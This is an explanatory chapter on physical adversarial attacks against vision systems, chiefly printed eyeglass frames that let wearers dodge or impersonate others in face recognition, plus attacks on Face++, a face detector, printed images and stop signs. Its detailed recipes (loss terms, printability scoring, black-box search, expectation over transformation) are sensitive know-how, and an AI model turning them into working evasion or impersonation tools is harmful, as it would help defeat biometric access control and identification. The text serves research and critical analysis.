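$$\sum_{x\in X}\text{loss}(x+\delta,\,t)\;+\;\kappa_1\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)\;+\;\kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)$$

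Here *X* is a set of photographs of the wearer, *t* is the target person, and the constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of the last two terms. The plus sign in *x* + δ is shorthand, since the new colours replace the pixels under the frames.

The first term gets the network to give the wrong name. Sharif (2019), in *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them*, uses the cross-entropy loss for the target's name. The formula printed in the 2016 paper differs slightly because it applies the softmax function a second time, to the network's probabilities. For dodging, the first term becomes minus the loss for the wearer's own name, so minimising the sum lowers the probability the network gives that name.

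The program adds up the loss over many photographs to find one pattern that works on all of them. A pattern computed from a single photograph might depend on its exact expression or shadow, which the wearer will never reproduce exactly in front of a camera. At every step, the program also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and tilts them by up to four degrees, because glasses move on a face. The pattern only has to work on pictures of one person, unlike the universal perturbations of the previous section, which had to work on thousands of unrelated pictures.

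The second term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i+1,j})^2+(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A row of five pixels has a total variation of 1 if its brightness rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and 4 if the pixels alternate between 0 and 1. Keeping the total variation low produces broad patches of gradually changing colour. Cameras record such patches more faithfully than sharp jumps between adjacent pixels, and the patches also look more like something a person might choose to wear.

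The third term is the non-printability score (NPS), which penalises colours that the printer cannot make. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette spread evenly over the range of possible colours, photographed it, and reduced the 10,000 or more colours in the photograph to 30 representative ones. A pixel's score is the product of its distances from those 30 colours, so a close match with any one of them makes the score low. The score for the frames is the sum over their pixels. Printers also distort the colours they can make. To correct this, the team recorded how each requested colour came out and requested whichever colour would print closest to the one they wanted.

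Unlike Szegedy and colleagues' objective, this one has no term that keeps the perturbation small. The limits on smoothness and colour take its place.

The pattern on the frames is calculated without any photograph of the target. All the photographs in *X* show the wearer, and the target appears only as one of the network's outputs. The colours come from the network's input gradients, and the objective does not reward a pattern for looking like the target to a human. In an early description of the frames, *Fooling Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2016) wrongly wrote that they carry elements of other people's faces.

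With about 30 photographs, one step took 53 seconds on a laptop, so a full run of 300 steps took about 4.4 hours. That left little time to try other values of κ₁ and κ₂, and better ones may exist.

### Three wearers and two retrained networks

Three of the paper's four authors wore the frames: Lujo Bauer, a white man of 41; Sruti Bhagavatula, a South Asian woman of 24; and Mahmood Sharif, a Middle Eastern man of 24. The celebrity network had not been trained to recognise them and would have misidentified them with or without the frames, so a successful dodge would have shown nothing about the frames' effect. Impersonation is also a harder and more realistic test when the network has been trained to recognise the impersonator.

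They therefore trained two more networks to recognize a group of people that included themselves. Both networks keep the first 37 layers of the celebrity network, which turn a face into a list of features, and add a new final stage that matches those features to names. They trained this stage on about 40 photographs per person. One network recognizes ten people: five from the laboratory and the actors Aaron Eckhart, Brad Pitt, Clive Owen, Drew Barrymore and Milla Jovovich. The other recognizes 143 people, made up of the three wearers and 140 celebrities. On photographs kept back for testing, the first network was right 97.43 per cent of the time and the second 96.75 per cent.

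Before testing the printed frames, the team drew frames onto existing photographs. These digital frames dodged all three networks every time. Impersonation always worked against the two smaller networks and worked on 55 of 60 photographs against the celebrity network. The team guessed that the other five failed because a network with 2,622 people to tell apart often has other people's regions between the wearer and the target, so the attack has to cross several boundaries.

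For the physical test, each wearer went through five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs in a room with no outside windows. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The photographs from the first session, taken without the test frames, supplied the set *X* and served as the comparison without an attack. The networks correctly identified all three people in every one of these photographs, with an average probability above 0.85. In the other four sessions, each person wore one pair for dodging and one for impersonation against each network. The team picked the targets at random.

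### Results in front of the camera

Dodging failed completely in one case, so the team made a larger pair of frames for Sharif that covered 10 per cent of the picture.

| Network | Wearer | Photographs given another name | Average probability of wearer's own name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | 0.01 |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | 0.03 |
| 10 people | Sharif, standard frames | 0% | not reported |
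| 10 people | Sharif, enlarged frames | 80% | 0.35 |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | 0.03 |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | below 0.01 |
| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | below 0.01 |

For impersonation, Sharif and colleagues also applied an acceptance threshold. Operators of real systems can set this threshold so that a face is identified only if the highest probability exceeds it. A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more legitimate users. With a threshold of 0.85, the ten-person network accepted 92.31 per cent of genuine photographs and made no false acceptances on the test photographs. For the 143-person network they chose 0.90, which accepted 92.01 per cent of genuine photographs and gave a false acceptance rate of 0.4 per cent. Eliminating these errors would have cut the acceptance of genuine photographs to 41.42 per cent.

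| Network | Wearer | Target | Named as target | Named as target, with threshold | Average probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% | 0.78 |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% | 0.75 |
| 10 people | Sharif, enlarged frames | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 143 people | Bauer | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |
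| 143 people | Bhagavatula | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 143 people | Sharif | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

The 0.90 figure for Carson Daly comes from the paper's table, while the text gives 0.99. The lower figure is possible but surprising, because if every photograph cleared a threshold of 0.90, the average would round to 0.90 only when nearly all of them barely cleared it.

The threshold nearly halved Bauer's success rate as Milla Jovovich and reduced that of the two weakest impersonations to zero, but it had no effect on the impersonations of John Malkovich or Carson Daly. Sharif and colleagues suspect that some targets are especially hard for some wearers, and expect a more refined attack to do better on those too. They report no threshold results for dodging. A threshold can only help someone who wants to stay unrecognised, because her own name must then rank first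 and also score above the threshold.

The two decimal places make the results look more exact than they are. A rate of 16.13 per cent would be five of 31 photographs, and the photographs in a session all show the same person in the same room. It is safer to treat the experiment as six impersonation attempts, of which four mostly worked and two mostly failed.

The same success rate also means different things for impersonation and dodging. In the teaching slides *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bauer imagines an attack that misleads the network on 90 per cent of video frames. That would be enough to get past a laptop's face login, which takes only one success, but useless for avoiding recognition at a political protest, where a single failure identifies the person. By this reasoning, even the one-in-six success rate for impersonating Clive Owen could threaten a login system with no threshold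 and no limit on attempts, while Bhagavatula's 97.22 per cent success rate at dodging would offer much less protection under continuous surveillance.

### The man the network knew in glasses

The ten-person network classified Bauer as Milla Jovovich when he wore the coloured frames, even though most of his face was visible, including all the features a person would use to judge his age and sex. This shows that the network is sensitive to the pattern on the frames, in the sense set out in the first section, but not that it uses any such pattern to recognise Jovovich herself, whose photographs presumably don't contain one.

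Sharif's failure to dodge recognition is more informative about what a network relies on. When he wore the standard frames, the ten-person network never identified him as anyone else. He was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues conjecture that this made the network likely to identify anyone in glasses as him. If so, the frames he wore to avoid recognition also made the network more likely to recognize him.

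Glasses would then have been a cue for identifying people, as snow was for identifying penguins in the first section. Relying on them did not hurt the network's performance during training, even though people can take off their glasses or borrow someone else's.

The 143-person network offers some support for the conjecture. It has the same first 37 layers and was trained to recognize the same man, yet he dodged it in every photograph with the standard frames. Some of the 140 celebrities in its training set probably wore glasses, so glasses would no longer have singled him out. A network with more people in it may also be easier for anyone to dodge because there are more wrong names it can output. But this can't fully explain the result, because Bauer and Bhagavatula had almost no trouble dodging the ten-person network.

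Bhagavatula's impersonation results also fit the conjecture. Her target on the ten-person network happened to be Sharif, and the threshold lowered her success rate much less than Bauer's. If glasses already made the network more likely to name Sharif, frames of any colour would have helped her. A direct test would be to photograph the other nine people in plain glasses and count how often the network names them as Sharif. The team did not do this, and it took the comparison photographs without the frames, so the 2016 results cannot separate the effect of the colours from the effect of wearing frames at all.

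In a later paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues drew ordinary-looking frames onto faces and found that these alone caused dodging in 7.81 per cent of cases with ten people and 26.87 per cent with 143. The colours of the 2016 frames therefore probably caused most of their effect, though plain frames can also cause errors. These figures are averages over many people, so they do not settle the question about Sharif.

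As a defence, Sharif and colleagues proposed classifiers that use the attributes of a face instead of pixel brightness, which they argued is closer to how people see faces. If their own conjecture is right, this defence has a problem. Wearing glasses is an attribute, so Sharif would find it hard to dodge a classifier that relied on it, but somebody else could easily mislead it.

### A commercial service and a face detector

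The team also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service that trains a recogniser on photographs its customers upload. They uploaded the training photographs from the ten-person network. For each picture they then submitted, the service returned only the three most likely names, each with a confidence score, so they had no gradient to guide the attack.

The researchers replaced the gradient with particle swarm optimisation, a search method. It starts with 25 pairs of frames in random, smoothly varying colours and submits a picture with each. Each pair's score is the target's rank among the three names, multiplied by the top name's confidence and divided by the target's confidence. The score falls to 1 when the target comes first. The search then moves all the pairs towards the best colours found so far, with some randomness, and submits new pictures. If the target is not among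 the three names, the search first works towards another person, because the target may appear along the way.

They tested four combinations of person and target, choosing two of them because the target was not among the first three names the service returned. They ran each combination three times, and every run succeeded.

| Person in the photograph | Target | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
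| Clive Owen | Bauer | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore | Bhagavatula | 134 |
| A 33-year-old Asian woman | Sharif | 25 |
| The same woman | Clive Owen | 59 |

These numbers are far below the 50,000 free queries a month that the service allowed. The team only drew the frames onto the photographs and never printed them or put them in front of a camera. The test therefore shows that an attacker can do without the network's parameters, but it doesn't show that the frames would work when worn.

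The woman who passed as Sharif needed an average of 25 queries, which is exactly one round of the search. The frames in that first round have random colours, so one of the random pairs was apparently enough to make the service identify her as Sharif. The service was trained on the same photographs as the ten-person network, in which only Sharif wore glasses. The result fits the conjecture about glasses, but one combination is weak evidence, and nobody outside the company could inspect the model. Randomly coloured frames also dodged the service immediately on several photographs, so the team concentrated on impersonation.

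A recognition system has to find a face before it can identify it, and the team's last experiment attacked this detection step. The target was the Viola-Jones detector, which was then very common. It passes each patch of a picture through a chain of classifiers, starting with the simplest, and counts the patch as a face only if all of them accept it. An attacker can therefore hide a face by making just one classifier reject it. Each classifier adds up the votes of many small tests of whether some measurement exceeds a threshold. A vote stays the same until the measurement crosses the threshold, so there is no useful gradient. Sharif and colleagues replaced each abrupt flip with a smooth S-shaped curve and followed the gradient of the smoothed version.

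Changing only the pixels on the face in digital images hid 19 of 20 faces from the detector. The average change was 16.06 steps per pixel, added up over the three colours, and some of the altered faces looked odd enough to attract attention. The researchers then digitally added glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses, black marks under the eyes and a winter hat, which they had picked for their colour and contrast, before changing the pixels. This hid all 20 faces and reduced the average extra change to 3.01 steps per pixel, which suggests that the accessories had already brought the detector close to missing the face.

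### How far the results reach

The physical evidence comes from tests on three people in one room, with one camera at a fixed distance. Sharif and colleagues thought these conditions realistic for a door inside a building, but not for a street, where the attacker can't control the light or her distance from the camera. Two years later, they described the original attack as robust only to minor changes in viewing angle, and noted that every wearer needed a new pair. When the team retested the method in 2019, with larger head movements and on networks whose training images included glasses, its average success rate was 67 per cent for dodging and 31 per cent for impersonation.

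Others have since used the frames to test defences. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) used the same frame shape to compute dodging attacks, again digitally, on a different ten-person classifier. It reports that the usual way of training a classifier on attacked images was not particularly effective against them. That training uses small changes spread over the whole picture, while the frames are a large change in one place. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes newer attacks on face recognition, including 3D-printed coverings and patterns of light projected onto the face.

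In the 2016 paper, the team called its attacks inconspicuous, arguing that people commonly wear glasses and that smooth colours look natural, but left testing this with observers for later. In a later study, 301 people judged whether pictured frames were real designs. They judged the patterns made by the 2016 method to be real much less often than genuine ones.

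## A network trained to design eyeglass frames

The colours of the 2016 frames were smooth and printable, but the calculation did not account for what real glasses look like, which is hard to express as a formula. Sharif and colleagues tried holding one colour channel fixed, and then using a program that draws symmetric or repeating patterns. Real frames often have neither property, and some of these attempts failed to mislead any recogniser. In their 2019 paper, they used examples instead of rules, training a network to design frames that resemble pictures of real ones and also mislead a face recogniser. The method extends the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other.

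### How a GAN trains

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a way to train a network that produces new pictures like those in a given collection. (Ian Goodfellow also led the work on the fast gradient sign method.) The generator, *G*, turns a list of random numbers *z* into a picture *G*(*z*). The discriminator, *D*, is an image classifier with two classes, genuine and generated. For a picture *x*, it returns *D*(*x*), the probability that *x* came from the collection. Both networks train on the same quantity:

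$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The first term is an average over genuine pictures, and the second is an average over generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise *V*, which is highest when *D* is 1 for every genuine picture and 0 for every generated one. It adjusts the generator's parameters to lower *V*, which means generating pictures for which *D* is higher. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) calls this a saddle point problem because the solution is a maximum for one network and a minimum for the other.

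In each round of training, the program takes a batch of genuine pictures and a batch of generated ones, updates the discriminator by one step, and then updates the generator by one step. The generator never receives a genuine picture and learns instead from the discriminator's input gradient, which the chain rule carries back to the generator's parameters.

A round is easy to work through if each picture is a single pixel. Suppose the genuine pictures all have brightness 0.8, and the generator so far outputs 0.3 whatever random numbers it receives. Give the discriminator one adjustable weight, *w*:

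$$D(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w(x-0.5)}}$$

When *w* is 0, the discriminator returns 0.5 for every input. *V* then rises with *w* at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.25, so a step size of 16 takes *w* to 4. In the generator's update, which comes next, *V* changes with the brightness of the generated pixel at a rate of −4 × 0.31, or −1.24, so a step size of 0.1 brightens the pixel by 0.124.

| Stage | *w* | Generated brightness | *D*, genuine | *D*, generated | *V* |
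|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 |
| After the discriminator's step | 4 | 0.300 | 0.77 | 0.31 | −0.63 |
| After the generator's step | 4 | 0.424 | 0.77 | 0.42 | −0.82 |

The next discriminator step would raise *w* to about 5.6 and bring the last probability back down to 0.39.

The generator's rate of −1.24 contains the factor 0.31, the discriminator's probability that the generated pixel is genuine. Early in training this probability can be close to zero, and then the generator hardly learns. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead. In the example, that makes the rate 4 × 0.69, or 2.76. If *D* were 0.01, the change would make the rate 99 times as large.

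For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns the density of genuine pictures at *x* divided by the combined density of genuine and generated pictures. If a kind of picture is three times as common in the collection as in the generator's output, the best answer is 0.75. Once the generator reproduces the collection exactly, the best answer is 0.5 everywhere and *V* returns to −log 4, or about −1.39, its value in the first row of the table. The proof assumes networks that can represent any function, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that it does not apply to real networks. In practice, a generator can also collapse, producing nearly the same picture from every random input.

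A simpler design would drop the discriminator and reward pictures for matching genuine ones pixel by pixel. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) illustrates the problem with this approach, using a network that predicts the next frame in a video of a turning head. Several next frames are possible, and their average gives the smallest expected squared pixel error, so the predicted head had blurred eyes and almost no ears. Adding a GAN loss produced a single sharp head. A network trained on pixel error to design eyeglass frames would presumably average tortoiseshell and bright blue in the same way.

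The discriminator is itself a classifier, so a generator might mislead it with patterns that look nothing like the collection. Goodfellow and colleagues raised this worry in 2014, citing the first adversarial examples. Unlike an ordinary classifier that has finished training, the discriminator has some protection because it keeps training on whatever the generator produces.

### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

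The published version of the GAN paper includes a paragraph distinguishing GANs from adversarial examples, because the shared word "adversarial" had already led people to confuse them. To make an adversarial example, an attacker changes one picture without changing the classifier, and the process doesn't produce a generative model.

The term "adversarial training" is more confusing because it names two procedures. TWIML AI's newsletter article *Oh so Adversarial, Part I* uses it for GANs, where two networks are pitted against each other to produce a generator. In research on robustness, it usually means training a single classifier on inputs attacked during training, so that it learns to resist them. The program computes each perturbation from the classifier's own input gradient, without a second network.

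The mathematics does not separate the two senses of "adversarial training" either. Burst (2019), in *Adversarial Training*, a blog post about language processing, distinguishes "injecting adversarial examples" from "min-max optimization", but researchers also write the robustness method as a min-max problem. Readers usually have to check which parameters change, because a GAN trains two networks and the robustness method trains one.

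### Adding a face recogniser

Sharif and colleagues' adversarial generative nets have three networks. The generator and the discriminator learn as in a GAN, with eyeglass frames as the collection. The third is a face recogniser that has already finished training and never changes. The generator's parameters move to lower this sum:

$$\sum_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\;-\;\kappa\sum_{z}\text{Loss}_F\big(x+G(z)\big)$$

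The first part is the GAN objective, which rewards frames that look genuine. In the second part, *x* is a photograph of the wearer, and *x* + *G*(*z*) is that photograph with the generated frames drawn on. For impersonation, Loss*F* is the probability that the recogniser gives the target minus the sum of its probabilities for everyone else. Since the probabilities add up to 1, Loss*F* equals twice the target's probability minus 1. If the target's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9, Loss*F* rises from −0.6 to 0.8. For dodging, the formula rewards a low probability for the wearer. Sharif and colleagues found that training was faster with this loss than with the cross-entropy loss they had used in 2016.

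The constant κ sets the balance between the two aims. The program first scales the two gradients to equal length. The team's chosen setting then gives three quarters of the weight to misleading the recogniser and one quarter to looking genuine. Training stops as soon as the recogniser gives the wrong answer, or after one pass through the data, because longer runs produced conspicuous frames.

To collect examples, the team ran 430 image searches that combined words for glasses with colours, trends and brands. The 26,520 results included cups and vases, so a small classifier kept only glasses on a white background with nobody wearing them, which left 8,340 pictures. Another program copied the colours and texture of each pair onto one fixed frame shape, twice per picture because its results vary, giving 16,680 training images. The team also changed every colour to the nearest one its printer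 could produce. The examples therefore already had printable colours, whereas the 2016 formula had needed a separate term for printability.

The generator takes 25 random numbers and outputs an image of 64 by 176 pixels. The team first trained it with the discriminator alone for 200 passes through the data, until it made ordinary-looking frames, and then added the recogniser to the training.

### What ordinary frames do to a recogniser

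This preliminary generator also gave the team a control, which the 2016 experiments had lacked. The team drew the generator's frames, which had no adversarial purpose, onto test photographs and counted the errors. The dodging rates in the previous section, 7.81 per cent with ten people and 26.87 per cent with 143, come from this test. Sharif and colleagues suspected that some people never wore glasses in their training photographs.

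The team retrained both networks, adding two copies of every training photograph with generated frames drawn on. Both extract features with the large VGG face network, which has about 269 million parameters. The team also trained two recognisers on OpenFace, a compact network of 3.7 million parameters meant for phones. These recognisers needed an extra layer and many more copies than the VGG networks did, and even then ordinary frames still misled them fairly often.

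| Recogniser, after retraining | Accuracy | Wrong name with ordinary frames |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 100% | 3% |
| VGG, 143 people | 98% | 5% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 100% | 14% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 86% | 22% |

A dodging rate for adversarial frames therefore means little without subtracting the rate for plain ones. On the first 143-person network, more than a quarter of the dodges would have happened without an attack. Plain frames caused impersonation much less often, producing a randomly chosen target's name in 0.79 per cent of cases with ten people and less than 0.01 per cent with 143. A successful impersonation is therefore much better evidence than a successful dodge that the colours had an effect.

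The control also gives evidence of what the recognisers rely on, arguably more than the attacks do. The team added glasses, an ordinary thing, to many otherwise ordinary photographs, much like moving the mallard onto snow. The changed names show that the recognisers' answers depended on how the area around the eyes looked. But drawing thick frames on a face both adds glasses and hides skin and eyebrows. A network might treat glasses as a mark of particular people, or the frames might cover features it uses. Retraining would help in both cases.

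One way to tell them apart would be to cover the same area with a plain patch. Another would be to list the people the network wrongly names, because a network that treats glasses as a mark of identity should mostly name people who wore glasses in the training images. The impersonation rates cannot replace this list, because when targets are picked at random, the average rate is the same whether the errors all name one person or are spread over everybody.

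Any eyewear result needs the same caution. If adversarial frames make a recogniser fail, the cause may be their colours, which are specific to the attack, or it may be an effect that any pair of glasses could have, through its presence or the parts of the face it covers.

### In front of the camera again

On existing photographs, the new frames dodged all four retrained recognisers every time and impersonated targets 88 to 100 per cent of the time. The team also tried a standard iterative attack that started from plain coloured frames and could change each pixel value by at most 0.12, or about 31 steps out of 255. It dodged in only 37 to 85 per cent of cases, under a strict criterion that the probability assigned to the wearer fall below 0.01. When the limit was raised to 0.47, it dodged every time. The previous section's rough estimate that a shift of 26 steps on the frames might be enough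 was therefore probably too low.

The physical tests used the same three wearers as in 2016. Each moved their head up and down, left and right, and in a circle. To keep the pattern working as the head turned, the team 3D-printed a pair of frames with green markers, photographed the wearer in them, and used the markers to place each generated pattern at the correct angle during training. They then printed the one of 48 candidate patterns that had worked best on a computer and filmed the wearer in it, keeping about 75 video frames per attack.

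Averaged over all the tests, dodging succeeded in 97 per cent of video frames, compared with 67 per cent for the 2016 method. For impersonation, Sharif and colleagues report averages of about 70 per cent and 31 per cent, although their individual results for the newer method average 68 per cent.

| Wearer | Dodging, 2016 method | Dodging, new method | Impersonation, 2016 method | Impersonation, new method |
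|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 9% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Bauer | 96% | 99% | 50% | 70% |
| Bhagavatula | 95% | 99% | 43% | 64% |

Almost all of the improvement in dodging comes from Sharif, because the old method already worked for the other two wearers. The team's significance tests treat the twelve combinations of wearer and network as separate cases, but they involve only three faces.

Sharif's results also complicate the 2016 conjecture about his glasses. By 2019, half of the training pictures in each batch had frames drawn on them, including pictures of other people, so glasses should have distinguished him far less. Yet the old method failed completely for him on three of the four networks, including the 143-person VGG network, even though he had dodged its 2016 counterpart in every photograph. Glasses may still have helped distinguish him in the unaltered half of the pictures, but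 something else about his face or his photographs probably mattered too.

The impersonation averages leave out failed attempts. When an attempt failed, usually because the pattern needed colours too close to pure black or white to print properly, the team picked another random target. It took 22 targets to get the 12 reported results. The results table shows the older method on the same final targets, so the comparison seems to favour the new method, whose failures had been discarded. Some of the 12 results are also weak. Bhagavatula passed as Daniel Radcliffe in 3 per cent of video frames, and in four of the 12, no frame cleared the recogniser's acceptance threshold.

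The team put a lamp to one side of the wearer and varied the light from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to a bright shop. They had modelled how the printed colours changed with the light and used that model in training. Dodging succeeded in 96 per cent of video frames and impersonation in 61 per cent. Without the lighting model, Sharif's dodging rate fell from 88 to 40 per cent, though with four networks this difference was only marginally significant. The wearers kept their heads still, so the team did not measure the combined effect of changing light and angle.

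Head angle mattered more than light. On the VGG networks, each degree of turning or nodding away from the camera multiplied the odds of success by about 0.94, so ten degrees nearly halved them. On OpenFace, ten degrees of nodding tripled the odds instead. A tilted face may be harder for the smaller network to recognise.

### Frames for strangers and for other networks

Each of these frames worked for only one person. Sharif and colleagues next trained generators on many people at once, to make frames that would also work for people outside the training group. With large groups, the patterns stopped looking like glasses, so the team sorted people into clusters of ten with similar faces and trained a generator for each cluster. After training on 100 people, a set of ten pairs let 92 per cent of the remaining people dodge the 143-person VGG network and 94 per cent dodge the OpenFace one. Training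 on five people and making five pairs worked for more than half.

These rates count a person as protected if any pair in the set works. The team chose the best set by checking candidates against the test pictures, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. It tested the frames only on a computer. Still, the result extends Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding about universal perturbations to a small patch of the picture. Many different faces lie near boundaries that the same few patterns can push them across.

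Frames made for one network sometimes misled another. The right control is again ordinary frames, tested on that second network.

| Frames made for | Tested on | Dodges that transferred | Errors with ordinary frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | OpenFace, 10 people | 63% | 14% |
| VGG, 143 people | OpenFace, 143 people | 88% | 22% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | VGG, 10 people | 10% | 3% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | VGG, 143 people | 12% | 5% |

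Transfer from VGG to OpenFace is far above the baseline. It is hard to tell whether transfer from OpenFace to VGG is too, since 10 per cent is three photographs out of 30. Without the last column, a reader might have taken both results as evidence that the networks share a weakness.

Later work changed the examples that shape the pattern. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) used generators such as StyleGAN, already trained on realistic pictures, to make eyeglass patterns that looked like parts of faces. A recogniser could plausibly use face-like patterns in ordinary photographs, but it would have little use for tortoiseshell. A successful attack doesn't show whether the recogniser uses these particular patterns in such photographs.

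### Whether people noticed

The 301 observers mentioned in the previous section were aged 18 to 73, and Sharif and colleagues recruited them online in the United States. The team told them it was developing an algorithm to design eyeglass patterns. Each participant saw 15 genuine designs and 15 attack designs in random order, and marked each as real or algorithm-generated. All the pictures had the same frame shape, so only the colours and textures differed.

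Participants marked the genuine designs as real 61 per cent of the time and the new generator's designs 47 per cent of the time. The new designs did better than those of the 2016 method, both for patterns meant only for the computer (49 against 31 per cent) and for those meant for printing (45 against 34 per cent). Frames that had to work for many people were marked as real only 38 per cent of the time. Limiting how far the older method could shift the colours, the usual way to hide an attack, did not make its patterns more convincing (30 per cent).

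The designs varied widely around these averages. The most convincing 26 per cent of the new computer-only designs seemed as real as the top half of the genuine ones, as did the most convincing 14 per cent of the printed attacks. An attacker can pick from many designs and would presumably wear one of these. However, the study didn't test whether the glasses would go unnoticed when worn. Participants looked at flat pictures of frames and knew that some were artificial, whereas a guard sees glasses on a moving face and has no particular reason to think about their design.

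The team also trained generators to make handwritten digits that a classifier with 99.48 per cent accuracy would misread. These images have no originals, so there is no perturbation to measure and no original label to use as the correct answer. The generators produced 600,000 digits, and the classifier misread 8.34 per cent of them. To select legible digits, a program ranked the misread ones by the discriminator's score multiplied by the classifier's probability for the intended digit, and kept the top tenth, 5,004 images. Calling these images adversarial examples assumes that people would read them as the intended digits, but the observer study covered only the glasses.

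## Printed objects, stickers and newer face recognition systems

Sharif and colleagues gave up on faint perturbations because printing changed the pixels far more than the attack did. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested faint perturbations in print in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, without accounting for the printer or the camera in their calculation. They then printed the altered pictures beside the originals, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and ran the classifier on the cropped photographs.

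"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared three attacks, each of which could change a pixel's value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The first was the fast gradient sign method. The second changed the picture in repeated small steps away from the correct class, and the third in small steps towards the class the network considered least likely. Each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures.

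| Attack | Accuracy on unaltered pictures, photographed | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on attacked pictures, photographed | Successful attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Repeated steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-class attack, which takes repeated steps, was the most effective on files but the least effective on paper. It reduced accuracy to 1 per cent on files, but after printing, accuracy was only about 11 points lower than on the unaltered pictures. Printing undid only an eighth of the successes of the cruder one-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps find subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which the printer and camera then disturb. A further test, which used only pictures that the classifier got wrong with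 high confidence, fits this explanation. Printing undid more of the repeated-step attacks (60 per cent) and fewer of the one-step attacks (5.1 per cent), so high confidence on a file did not reliably predict that an attack would survive printing.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with six pictures and found that printing destroyed ordinary perturbations, including one-step ones, at budgets of 2 to 16 steps. Perturbations computed to account for printing survived, and in many cases reduced accuracy to zero. Six pictures are too few to explain the disagreement with the 2016 figures, but both studies found faint patterns that a camera can record.

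### The objection from a moving camera

Photographing a page with a phone held straight above it is an easy test for an adversarial example. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a moving car's distance and angle to a stop sign change steadily. They attacked YOLO, an object detector, which finds and labels every object in a scene instead of giving the whole picture one label. They then printed the altered signs and photographed them from two distances.

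At half a metre, YOLO detected 29 per cent of the signs altered with the repeated-step attack, compared with 65 per cent of the unaltered ones. At a metre and a half the rates were 27 and 28 per cent, so the attack had lost almost all its effect. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance. One-step perturbations computed against a sign classifier, however, had coarser patterns and became more effective with distance. Detection fell to 7 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for unaltered signs.

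Lu and his colleagues also drove a car towards altered signs. YOLO misclassified one sign as a sports ball in two video frames and classified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over many frames would still stop. They left open whether anyone could make an adversarial example that works from most viewpoints, and thought that such an example would reveal a good deal about how networks represent patterns.

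Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* reported that an answer came within five days. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, first confirmed the problem. A network labelled his picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by 0.2 per cent restored the label "tabby cat". He then computed a new perturbation that kept the wrong label under random changes of size, angle and position.

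### Averaging the loss over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call the method expectation over transformation. A transformation *t* is anything that happens to the picture on its way to the classifier, such as a rotation, a change of light or camera noise. The attacker chooses a range of transformations and looks for the perturbation with the lowest average loss over that range:

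$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\text{loss}\big(t(x+\delta),\,l\big)+\lambda\, d\big(t(x+\delta),\,t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *l* is the chosen wrong label, and *d* measures how different the altered and original pictures would look to a person after the same transformation. The constant λ sets how much that difference counts.

An invented example shows the effect of averaging. Two candidate patterns are each viewed from two angles and at two levels of light. The table gives the probability of the wrong label in each view, with the loss in brackets.

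| View | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Front, bright | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.70 (0.36) |
| Front, dim | 0.30 (1.20) | 0.60 (0.51) |
| Side, bright | 0.02 (3.91) | 0.60 (0.51) |
| Side, dim | 0.01 (4.61) | 0.55 (0.60) |
| Average loss | 2.44 | 0.49 |

An attack computed only from the front view in bright light would produce pattern A, which fails as soon as the camera moves. Averaging over many views gives pattern B, which is less convincing than A is from the front but succeeds in every view. The logarithm in the loss helps because it penalises one complete failure more than several mediocre results.

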